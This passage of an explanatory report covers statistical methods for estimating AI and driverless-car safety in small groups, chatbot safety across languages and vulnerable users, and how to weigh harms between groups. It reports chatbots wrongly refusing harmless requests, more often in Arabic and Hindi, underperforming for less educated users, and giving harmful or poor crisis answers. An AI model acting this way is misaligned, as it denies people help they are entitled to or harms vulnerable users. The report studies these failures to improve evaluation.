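| 100 | 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 3.9% | 4.0% |

Pooling is most dangerous when a group has few tests and the detector fails on it for a reason that doesn't apply to the other groups, such as an outline that was rare in its training data. Pooling wheelchair users with people who use walking frames or mobility scooters makes more sense than pooling them with everyone. An evaluator should also publish the group's raw count beside the pooled estimate, because an estimate of 1.6% can hide the fact that the detector failed in 4 of the group's 100 tests.

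A pooling method that tests well may still give poor estimates for groups that differ from the average. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) compares two ways of estimating average scores for small groups in educational assessments. Where the groups were similar and a cell held three or fewer people on average, the method that pooled more heavily had an average error of 6.8, compared with 19.3 for the other. The paper attributes this largely to the method's design, since pulling an estimate towards the overall average makes it look accurate when the true value is close to that average. All of these cells were Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native groups. In the pedestrian data described earlier, Pacific Islanders and Native Americans had death rates at night far above those of white Americans, so assuming that such groups resemble the average would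 have been badly wrong.

### SureMap

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) introduces a pooling method for groups defined by several features at once. It treats the failure rate for women over 64, for example, as the sum of an effect shared by everyone, an effect of being a woman, an effect of being over 64 and a remainder specific to that combination. The estimate for older women therefore uses data from younger women and older men, whereas ordinary partial pooling moves every group's estimate towards one overall rate.

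The method needs only each group's average, its number of tests and one estimate of chance variance shared by all groups. It sets the strength of pooling at each level with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates a method's error when the true rates are unknown, so no scarce data has to be set aside for tuning. Because the method uses summaries, several customers of the same AI model can also pool their results without sharing individual records.

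To test SureMap, Khodak and colleagues drew small samples from large datasets and compared the estimates with the rates in the full data. One test used about 100,000 hospital records of diabetes patients, divided by race, sex and age. Another asked a language model, Llama 3 70B, to predict people's incomes from census records. SureMap beat every competing method in both, with the largest gains in small groups. In a speech recognition test, it did about as well as an older pooling method, but giving every group the overall rate worked best when data were extremely scarce.

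Sharing data between customers helped more. Khodak and colleagues treated 50 US states and territories as separate customers of an income model trained on data from California. With a tenth of the data, SureMap roughly halved the typical error of separate estimates and improved on them in all but two states or territories. It beat the methods that used a single customer's data even when only one other customer's results were available. Most of the gain came from pooling towards the overall rate and the rates for single features, so an evaluator could get much of the benefit from a simpler model.

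These results support using SureMap to describe how error rates vary, but they are weaker evidence for using it on rare safety failures. The researchers mainly measured success by average error across groups, so a method could do well while missing one dangerous group. They left out groups with fewer than 40 records because those groups had no reliable true rate to compare with. The model also assumes that measured rates are roughly normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when there are 0 or 1 failures in 100 tests. Khodak and colleagues warn that the estimates tend to understate differences between groups, which could make a system look fairer than it is, and they urge evaluators to look at confidence intervals as well.

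### Average guarantees and guarantees for each group

Some methods go beyond estimating a rate and guarantee that it stays below a limit. Syed and Yasaei's system, for example, screens bedside monitor alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes deadly heart rhythm. In their benchmark, 71% of these alarms were false. The system can silence an alarm, let it stand or refer it for review, and it guarantees with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of the alarms it silences are genuine.

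The overall rate met the limit every time, but the rate for alarms with no usable pulse signal did not. These made up about 6% of evaluations and left only electrical readings of the heart. Across three sets of runs, 16 of the 213 silenced alarms without a pulse signal were genuine (7.5%), compared with 180 of 6,133 where all the signals were present (2.9%), so the risk was 2.6 times as high.

The guarantee still held, because it covers only the average. Alarms without a pulse signal were about 3.4% of the silenced alarms in these two categories, so all of them could have been genuine without breaking the 5% limit, provided fewer than 1.7% of the others were. In general, an overall limit L puts no limit on the rate within a group whose share is smaller than L.

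The exact ratio is uncertain. The same alarms recur across the three sets of runs, so the counts overstate the evidence. The system exceeded the limit for this kind of alarm in two of the three sets, and in the worst set the interval ran from 3.8% to 18.1%. The figures also don't show that the system is more likely to silence a genuine alarm when the pulse signal is missing, because that would require dividing the number silenced by all genuine alarms of that kind.

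#### Why separate guarantees can fail too

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined calibration across patient groups for forecasts of Alzheimer's disease in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*. Each forecast of a patient's future test results comes with a range that should contain the true values for, say, 95% of patients. Researchers can calibrate the width of that range on all patients together or on each group separately. In 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target, at least one of these standard methods produced ranges that contained the high-risk group's true values less often than they should have.

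For patients with the most severe symptoms, the common range covered 87.5% of visits instead of 95%, because forecasts for these patients had larger errors. More data from other patients would not fix that. Calibrating on this group alone lowered coverage to 72.5%, because each run had few such patients to calibrate on. If a group has n patients and the method uses the largest error among them, the range covers a new patient with probability at most n / (n + 1), which is 80% for four patients.

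The researchers' repair gives each group its own range, rotates which patients serve for calibration to make fuller use of the group's data, and keeps the range at least as wide as the common one when both problems are present. Coverage for the most severe patients rose to 95%, but their forecasts became less precise, with ranges about 1.6 times as wide as a common range based on the fuller data.

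#### How much data each group needs

Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, prove a minimum number of calibration examples for methods that use only a group's own data and assume nothing about how failures are distributed. If n harmless examples and one case where the system would fail are shuffled, and n of them are used for calibration, the failure is left as the next case with probability 1 / (n + 1). The calibration data then contain no failures. If 1 / (n + 1) is above the risk limit, the method therefore has to use its most cautious setting even when it sees no failures in calibration. With a 1% limit, a group needs at least 99 calibration examples before the method can use a less cautious setting.

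That minimum applies to a guarantee that holds on average over repeated calibrations. A developer who wants 95% confidence in one particular calibration needs about three times as much data, even with no failures:

| Limit on the failure rate | Minimum for an average over calibrations | Minimum for 95% confidence, no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

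If the 95% confidence has to cover 20 groups at once, the 1% limit takes about 600 examples in each group, or 12,000 altogether.

In practice, many groups have too few examples for a separate guarantee. Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, studied a system that answers requests to a personal assistant from stored responses when it is confident that it has understood them. Basu tried to guarantee, with 90% confidence, a wrong-answer rate of at most 10% for each of eight kinds of request. Only calendar requests, with 167 examples, got the guarantee. The other seven kinds had between 32 and 78 examples each, fewer than the roughly 120 that Basu recommends. That recommendation partly reflects a conservative formula. The exact binomial bound needs only 22 examples if none of them fails, so some of the other kinds might have qualified with it.

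Guarantees for small groups can also be more cautious than necessary. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) calculates that the correction for limited data can raise a 90% target by about 3 percentage points in a group of 32 people, compared with 0.3 points in a group of 355. The smaller group therefore gets vaguer predictions for the same guarantee.

### Choosing a remedy

Oversampling is usually the best remedy when tests are easy to run, as with a chatbot or a detector with plenty of photographs. If the developer in the first example gives the small group 10,000 of the 20,000 tests instead of 1,000, that group's bound falls from 0.3% to 0.03%, while everyone else's rises only from 0.016% to 0.03%. The developer then has to weight each group by its share of real use when calculating the overall rate, because the test set no longer matches real use. Oversampling helps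 less when few people in the group are available to test, because repeating tests on the same few wheelchair users mostly adds precision about those users.

Targeted tests are good at finding failures that are common in a particular situation. If a car misses a pedestrian wearing reflective strips half the time, five runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one miss. Kidd and Spivey tested only three cars and showed that reflective clothing can be a serious problem. Targeted tests are poor at showing that a failure is rare, and using them to estimate the failure rate in ordinary driving requires knowing how often the situation occurs.

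A developer can run as many simulated tests as it wants. If a million simulated crossings produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0003%, but only for the simulator. If the simulated wheelchair reflects light or moves differently from a real one, the true rate could be far higher, and more simulated crossings won't reveal it. The developer should run some of the same crossings on a track and check that the system detects the person at about the same distances as in simulation. Simulation is most useful for choosing which real tests to run.

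Pooling is worth using when the groups probably fail for similar reasons and no one can collect more data soon. The gain may be small. Basu had only 134 examples from one assistant and used results from a larger, related dataset to help calibrate the system. At a 5% limit, the system could answer 6.9% of requests from stored responses, up from 5.5% without the extra data. Pooled estimates seem better suited to deciding which groups to test next than to declaring a small group safe.

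Sometimes there are too few tests to tell how safe a system is for a small group. No failures in 20 tests is consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%, so reporting "no difference found" would be misleading. The evaluator should publish the number of failures and tests along with the upper bound on the failure rate, and the developer can restrict what the system does until there are more data. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a system in which several language models debate a question. The system answers only if a lower bound on its chance of being right is high enough, and otherwise passes the question to a person. On one hard set of 756 questions, it answered 9% by itself.

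Restricting a system that silences heart alarms makes it only slightly less useful. If Syed and Yasaei's system never silenced alarms that lack a pulse signal, it would silence about 3% fewer alarms and avoid 16 of the 196 mistakes in the two categories. The equivalent for a driverless taxi might be to refuse trips on unlit roads, but people who live there would lose the service.

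## Measuring chatbot safety across languages and users

A chatbot that refuses a lot of questions can look safer while giving some people a worse service. Evaluators therefore count wrongful refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful answers, such as help with a fraud. They also count poor answers to people in distress, such as those that encourage a delusion or fail to mention a crisis line. Evaluators should measure harmful answers as a share of harmful requests, wrongful refusals as a share of harmless requests, and poor crisis answers as a share of conversations with people in distress.

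All these rates can vary between users. Developers often write safety training data in English and translate it by machine, so a model may behave less reliably in other languages. A user's age and state of mind mainly affect how much harm a given answer does. A user's knowledge affects whether they notice a mistake. For example, a nurse may spot a wrong dose that a worried parent would follow.

### Results by language

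An international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI systems, published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later one. The second exercise, described by Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, compared results across languages. It tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). Some languages had only part of the set. Cantonese, for example, had 148 prompts.

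Human annotators judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but the institutes did not disclose which model was which. The better model scored at least 80% in every language and the worse one at least 60%, and all languages were within about 10% to 15% of English. The gaps were larger for some kinds of harm. On jailbreaking, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean or Kiswahili. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

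Translation makes these comparisons less exact than they look. The Canadian institute judged the Cantonese answers by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired in 2016, so a prompt meant to test whether the model would help infringe that copyright was not a valid test. The models also produced more meaningless or invented text in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Such text rarely helps anyone commit a crime, so a metric that counted only harm could give a good score to a model that can barely write the language. Requiring answers to be relevant avoids this, but the resulting rate counts unsafe and useless answers together.

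*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scores 14 newer models on 670 English prompts and on 2,680 prompts in four languages, including English. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming each language has the same number of prompts.

| Model | English | All four languages | The three other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
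| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Higher scores mean safer answers. The published drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash is 0.12, but it compares English with a four-language average that includes English. The drop from English to the other three languages is about 0.16 on average, and it could be much larger in one of them. If two had matched English at 0.65, the third would have scored 0.17. Across the 12 models without perfect scores, the average drop was 0.03, and the choice of model mattered far more than the language. An automated grader marked the answers and may be less accurate in some languages than others, so a difference of 0.03 is weak evidence that safety varies by language.

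*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a clearer gap in a small test of an older model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was given the same 75 harmful requests in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, 5 in Tagalog, 7 each in Hindi and Yoruba, and 8 each in Swahili and Bengali, or 35 out of 375 (9.3%) outside English. If 95% of its users wrote in English and the rest were spread evenly over the other five languages, its overall rate of unsafe answers would be about 0.5%, while the rate in Swahili and Bengali would still be 10.7%.

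With 75 requests per language, the ranking of the five languages means little, because 8 unsafe answers are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 20%. The difference from English is too large to attribute to chance, although machine translation and automated grading may account for part of it. The difference also agrees with a 2024 finding, cited in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), that chatbots were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training text as in well-resourced ones, even when users weren't trying to get it.

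#### Per-language figures in system cards

AI companies publish test results for a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists, for each language tested, the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer and the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

| Language | Harmful answers | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89% | 0.37% |
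| Russian | 0.39% | 0.35% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 0.36% | 0.56% |
| French | 0.28% | 0.54% |
| Korean | 0.28% | 0.82% |
| Hindi | 0.22% | 1.06% |
| Arabic | 0.13% | 1.09% |
| All seven | 0.36% | 0.68% |

The model gives harmful answers most often in English, at nearly seven times the Arabic rate, but it wrongly refuses Arabic speakers about three times as often as English speakers. The simplest explanation is that the model is more cautious in Arabic and Hindi, so those users get somewhat less help but are also exposed to less harm. An evaluator who looked at only one of these rates would draw the wrong conclusion about which users are better served. The differences are small in absolute terms, and Anthropic gives no margins of error for individual languages.

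The figures in the bottom row are simple averages of the seven languages, so they match the overall rates only if people use each language equally. If 80% of requests were in English and the rest were spread evenly across the other six languages, the harmful-answer rate would be 0.77%, more than double the published figure, and the wrongful-refusal rate would fall to 0.44%. The card also covers none of the languages with the most unsafe answers in the Llama test, so a model could score well in all seven and still do badly in Swahili.

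The headline result in the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 pools the same seven languages. Anthropic reports that the model answered 96.34% of harmful requests harmlessly when used directly, without the instructions the company adds in its own app. If each language counted equally, the overall failure rate of 3.66% could mean the same rate in every language, or about 26% in one language and none in the others. Opus 4.6 scored 99.64%, but on different test prompts, so the drop doesn't show that the models got worse. On the newer prompts, Opus 4.8, the previous model in the series, scored 97.46%.

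An "overall" safety rate may not cover every language. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives an "overall" harmless rate of 98.76%, but the company ran those tests only in English.

### When the same answer is safe for one person and harmful for another

A daily calorie target is ordinary advice for a healthy person who wants to lose weight, but it can be dangerous for someone with anorexia. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 scored slightly below recent models partly because it sometimes gave people personal numeric targets in conversations about disordered eating. The illness was at least a topic in those conversations, but if a user never mentions it, a grader who reads only the question and answer will see nothing wrong.

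*Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu et al., 2025) measured how safety ratings change when evaluators know the user's circumstances. The study collected advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for invented users with different levels of vulnerability. Evaluators who did not know the user's circumstances rated the answers for highly vulnerable users at about 5 out of 7, which counts as safe. Evaluators who did know rated the same answers at about 3, which counts as somewhat unsafe. An average over all users would mostly hide the low scores for vulnerable users. If 5% of users were highly vulnerable and an answer scored 3 for them and 5 for everyone else, its average would be 4.9.

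Test questions can include the user's circumstances. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive areas, each written with and without the user's background. Safety scores for six leading models were 43.2% higher with the background, so models can adapt their advice when given this information. But when Kempermann and colleagues used prompts containing only what people said they would disclose, scores did not improve significantly. Real users seem to leave out much important information. A benchmark whose questions include a full medical and financial history will therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is in use, unless the chatbot asks for these details itself.

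Information about the user may also change a model's answers, sometimes for the worse. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara put a short invented biography before factual questions and varied the person's education, command of English and country. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 tended to do worse for people with less education or weaker English, especially those with both. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of questions from less educated people who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% without a biography.

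Developers have since replaced all three models, so these numbers don't describe current ones. Claude Opus 4.6's higher refusal rates in Arabic and Hindi show that a 2026 model can still serve some users less well, but they concern the language of the request, not the user's education. To find out whether a user's education still affects the answers, a developer would need to do little more than run the same biographies through current models, and could do so before each release. The biographies are a weakness of the method, because few people start a conversation with a chatbot by stating their schooling. Evaluators could get closer to real use by writing the question as a person with weaker English would.

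### People in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the shares of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* multiplied two of these shares by the 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* has since put the number of weekly users above 900 million. The last column applies the 2025 shares, which may have changed since, to that newer number.

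| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week (800 million users) | People a week (900 million users) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1,200,000 | 1,350,000 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1,200,000 | 1,350,000 |

The estimates count people who brought their distress to the chatbot, and they don't show that the chatbot caused or worsened their condition. The categories overlap, so the rows can't be added up.

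The share of messages that show signs of psychosis or mania is smaller than the share of users who show them, because people in crisis also ask about recipes and homework. If these users send as many messages as anyone else, about one in seven of their messages contains the signs. Counting messages or conversations makes the problem look smaller than counting people does, and an overall failure rate makes it look smaller still.

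Suppose a chatbot answers 1% of messages about suicide badly and 0.36% of all other messages badly. If 0.05% of messages are about suicide, the overall failure rate is 0.9995 × 0.36% + 0.0005 × 1% = 0.360%. If an update raised the failure rate on messages about suicide tenfold, to 10%, the overall rate would rise only to 0.365%. Anthropic's margin of error for the overall rate of Claude Opus 4.6 is 0.05 percentage points, about eleven times that change. If each of the 1.35 million people sent one message about suicide a week, the number who got a bad answer each week would rise from 13,500 to 135,000.

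The weekly figure is also a poor guide to how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total is somewhere between 1.35 million, which assumes the same people show signs of suicidal planning every week, and about 70 million, which assumes they are different people each week.

Rare events are also hard to count. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 500 of a million messages have suicidal content, a detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 450 messages correctly and 9,995 incorrectly. The measured share would be about 1%, twenty times the true one. Estimates as low as OpenAI's require either a very low false alarm rate or people who check a sample of the flagged messages, and OpenAI warns that small changes in method can change its numbers a lot.

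Because random sampling finds so few cases, evaluators collect difficult conversations on purpose. On a set of more than 1,000 about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated graders found that the updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so evaluators can use the set to compare the two versions but not to estimate how often ChatGPT fails people in crisis.

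Conversation length is worth measuring separately. Claude Opus 5 on its own gave harmless answers to 99.28% of single messages about suicide and self-harm, but responded appropriately throughout only 69% (± 9 points) of longer simulated conversations. In Anthropic's app, where the model gets extra instructions, the figures were 100% and 90%. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because a long conversation fails if any part of it goes wrong. A model with an independent 98% chance of handling each message correctly would get through a 20-message conversation without error only 67% of the time. Still, people in crisis do have long conversations, and the single-message score alone would make the problem look almost solved.

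Newer models may do better. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI ran long simulated conversations about self-harm and found that about 99% of its newer models' responses followed its safety policies, up from 86% for an earlier model. This is a rate per response, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's rate per conversation. If conversations had 20 responses each, and every response had an independent 1% chance of breaking the policies, about 18% of conversations would contain a violation.

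### Minors

Averages also hide the teenagers of most concern. In October 2026, OpenAI said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours in a row. Those long sessions matter most if safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, but the average does not show them.

Age bands can also be too broad. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a panel of over 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, of whom 13.1% had asked generative AI for mental health advice. The share was 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21. If the panel was spread evenly across the nine years of age, the share among those aged 13 to 17 was about 6%. Bad advice may do more damage to this younger group, even though a much smaller share of them had asked for it.

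OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. It turns on when a user is, or seems to be, under 18, and can send alerts to parents. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, tested it with more than a dozen accounts whose users discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that alerts often came late or not at all and that the chatbot did not reliably suggest a crisis line. OpenAI objected that linking a parent's account can take hours and that much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active.

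Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that no account produced a timely alert. This result matters more than the small size of the test. If as few as six accounts were properly linked and none produced a timely alert, the 95% upper bound on the rate of timely alerts is about 39%, provided the accounts behave like those of real families. Even a 39% rate would be poor for a crisis warning. A test using only accounts linked for several days would answer OpenAI's objection.

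A high "child safety" score doesn't mean that a chatbot is safe for children. Anthropic's evaluations under that name mainly measure whether the model helps people who want to abuse or exploit children, and the company's consumer app is for adults only. Claude Opus 5 gave harmless answers to every harmful one-message request in this category. In longer conversations, it behaved appropriately 86% of the time on its own and 99% of the time in the app. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 describes its child safety and mental health results as comparable to Opus 5's, but these results don't measure how either model would treat a distressed 14-year-old.

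### Who decides that an answer is unsafe

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers, so evaluators usually have another language model grade them. The joint exercise by the safety institutes checked such a grader against people in each language. Vij and colleagues report these rates of disagreement:

| Language | Grader and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay | 5% or less |
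| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The disagreement in Japanese is larger than the 10% to 15% gap between languages that the exercise was meant to measure. The grader's most common mistake was to accept answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful content. Scarce training text alone does not explain the problem, since Japanese and Mandarin fared worse than Kiswahili and Malay.

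Errors like this can reverse a comparison. If p is the true share of unsafe answers, s the share of them that the grader catches and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, the measured share is

m = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose 20% of answers are unsafe in English and 25% in Japanese, and the grader never flags a safe answer. If it catches 95% of the unsafe answers in English but only half of those in Japanese, the measured rates are 19% and 12.5%, and Japanese looks safer. The true rate is p = (m − f) / (s − f), where m is the measured rate, s is the share of unsafe answers the grader flags, and f is the share of safe answers it flags. Because s and f differ between languages, people must grade a sample in each language to estimate them.

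This check is still needed with special-purpose graders, often called guard models. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that developers now claim coverage of 17 or even 119 languages but rely substantially on machine-translated English safety data. It cites an independent evaluation of hate speech in South-East Asian languages, in which accuracy was lowest in Tagalog. Tagalog also had the fewest unsafe answers in the Llama test, which a guard model graded. The difference was 5 answers against 8, so it could be chance, or the guard model may have missed more unsafe answers in Tagalog.

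Human graders disagree too. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether answers to people in distress were desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If two clinicians each called 30% of the answers undesirable at random, they would agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Agreement of 74% would then give a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.38. An automated score of 91% against such judgments shows mainly that a model's answers match one reasonable view of good care.

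Disagreement about whether a chatbot's responses are safe depends partly on who the raters are. The DICES dataset, by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), contains chatbot conversations that a large and varied group of people rated for safety. One part has 350 conversations, each rated by more than 100 people in the United States. The other has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India. DICES includes every rating along with the rater's gender, age and ethnicity, whereas most safety datasets include only the majority verdict of a few raters.

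*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed 252 people's ratings of 1,340 conversations, using a model that pools information between groups. The ratings varied with combinations of the raters' traits as well as with single traits, and the combined effects of ethnicity and gender were especially strong among South Asian and East Asian women. An evaluator who balanced the raters by gender and by ethnicity separately could still have very few South Asian women.

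Majority voting removes these differences from the result. Suppose 80% of raters come from a group in which 20% of people find an answer unsafe, and the other 20% come from a group in which 70% do. Overall, 30% of raters find it unsafe. A panel of three raters drawn at random will call the answer safe 78% of the time, and a very large panel will almost always do so, although most people in the smaller group would disagree. Adding raters makes the verdict more consistent but no more representative of that group. The evaluator can avoid this by recruiting enough raters from each group and publishing the share in each group who found the answer unsafe.

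## Combining the results into one judgement

Decision-makers who have separate results for each group still have to make a single decision about a system. A regulator has to license it or refuse it, and a company with several versions has to choose one to release, even if different versions suit different people best.

A hypothetical city could replace its human-driven cars with one of three automated systems. The invented figures below are serious injuries per year, assuming people travel the same amount in every case.

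| | Car occupants | Pedestrians by day | Pedestrians at night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| System A | 30 | 15 | 25 | 70 |
| System B | 48 | 16 | 16 | 80 |
| System C | 36 | 18 | 20 | 74 |

Each system would injure fewer people than today's drivers do. System A protects car occupants best but injures more pedestrians at night than they do, as a car might if its cameras worked poorly in the dark. System B lowers harm to every group by a fifth. System C comes close to A's total without raising harm to pedestrians at night.

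### Three rules that lead to different systems

If the city wants the least total harm, it will choose A, which prevents 30 injuries a year.

The worst-group result here is the highest ratio of any group's harm to that group's harm today. It is 25 / 20 = 1.25 for A, 20 / 20 = 1 for C and 0.8 for B, so anyone who wants the best worst-group result will choose B.

The city could also rule out any system that makes a group worse off, then choose the one with the lowest total from the rest. This rule excludes A and selects C, which has a total of 74 compared with 80 for B.

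The worst-group rule can favour different systems depending on whether it uses injury counts or rates per hour. Car occupants have the most injuries under all three systems, so A wins on counts with 30. Suppose, though, that people spend ten times as long in cars, and four times as long walking by day, as they do walking at night. Pedestrians at night then have the highest injury rate per hour under every system, and B wins again because its rate for them is the lowest.

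If a single score counts an injury to a pedestrian at night as w other injuries, any of the three options can have the lowest score, depending on w. The scores are 45 + 25w for A, 64 + 16w for B and 54 + 20w for C. A has the lowest score when w is below 1.8, C when it is between 1.8 and 2.5, and B when it is above 2.5.

Each threshold is the number of other people injured for each pedestrian spared at night. Choosing C over A spares 5 pedestrians at night but injures 9 other people, which gives 1.8. Choosing B over C spares 4 but injures 10, which gives 2.5. Today's score is 80 + 20w, so even A is an improvement unless w is above 7.

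Combining the results into a single figure always involves a choice of weights like this. Adding up injuries without weights sets w to 1. Anthropic's simple average over seven languages, described earlier, gave Arabic and English equal weight. A no-worse rule also sets weights, though odd ones. An injury that takes the total for pedestrians at night above today's 20 outweighs any number of other injuries, while an injury below that level counts the same as anyone else's.

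### Why a lower total may not be enough

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, consider positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient for approving automated cars. One of their main worries is risk transfer, which system A would cause. They quote transport researcher Noah Goodall's remark that automated cars that kill 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians may be unacceptable, although they save a net 900 lives.

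Rejecting Goodall's car by weighting alone would mean counting one pedestrian's death as worse than ten occupants' deaths, which few people would defend. If the car is unacceptable, the reason probably has more to do with who chose the risk. Occupants benefit from the car, while pedestrians may not. Germany's ethics commission applied a similar idea to single crashes. As Koopman and Widen summarise its rule, a car should not shift harm onto people who don't directly benefit from automation.

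Two of their hypothetical cases raise different objections. In one, road deaths halve, but everyone who still dies is a child getting on or off a school bus. Those children are far worse off than today, so a no-worse rule would catch the problem. In the other, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because an automated car rolled through a stop sign. Every group of pedestrians may be safer, and the objection is to how the car drives.

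Koopman and Widen think a good overall record shouldn't excuse negligent driving. A person who has driven perfectly for 40 years is still guilty if she runs a red light while drunk and causes a crash. That seems right for deciding who should pay for a crash, but it is a weaker reason to refuse a licence, because more people would die without the cars. A regulator could license the cars and order the manufacturer to fix the negligent driving.

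In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines affluent robotaxi passengers who face no risk of death while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples. Cars killed 7,522 pedestrians in the United States in 2022, so tripling would mean about 22,600 pedestrian deaths, still well below the roughly 40,000 people who now die on US roads each year. If all other road deaths disappeared, about 32,500 other people would live and 15,000 more pedestrians would die, or about 2.2 lives saved for each additional pedestrian death. Koopman asks whether a pedestrian's death should count as twice or three times as bad as an occupant's. In his example, the change is a net gain if it counts twice as much and a net loss if it counts three times as much.

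How often real systems transfer risk is unclear. Waymo's crash record makes it unlikely that its taxis transfer risk to pedestrians. Reports from San Francisco are more worrying. The fire department there recorded 74 incidents involving robotaxis, many of which got in the way of emergency crews. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of them happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The Tenderloin is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls, so its 15% of the incidents may only reflect its share of fire engine trips. Its residents bear the delays either way, but showing that robotaxis transfer risk to them would require comparing robotaxis with human drivers on the same streets.

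#### What the total is compared with

A total can also look good because the benchmark is weak. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet of automated cars with 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, in which the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking. The computer driver is worse than a person driving the same car. They call this a risk subsidy, because one feature's safety benefit offsets the harm another adds. They cite a 2023 analysis by Goodall in which early users of one driving automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than with it off.

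The same thing could happen in the city. If none of today's cars had pedestrian automatic braking and the city fitted it to all of them, the 32% daylight reduction that Cicchino found would cut daytime pedestrian injuries from 20 to about 14. Systems A, B and C would injure 15, 16 and 18 pedestrians by day, so all three would fail a no-worse rule against human drivers with automatic braking.

The example also assumes that people travel the same amount. Koopman expects cheap driverless rides to increase driving and draw passengers away from safer buses and trains, so he prefers to measure harm per person rather than per mile. If people drove 50% more under system A and injuries rose in proportion, the total would be 105, slightly above today's.

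Koopman and Widen add that when every car runs the same software, one faulty update can cause many crashes at once. The average number of injuries per year does not show this risk. A system that injures 60 people a year for nine years and 160 in the tenth has the same average as one that injures 70 every year, but a city might reasonably prefer the second.

#### The European recommendations

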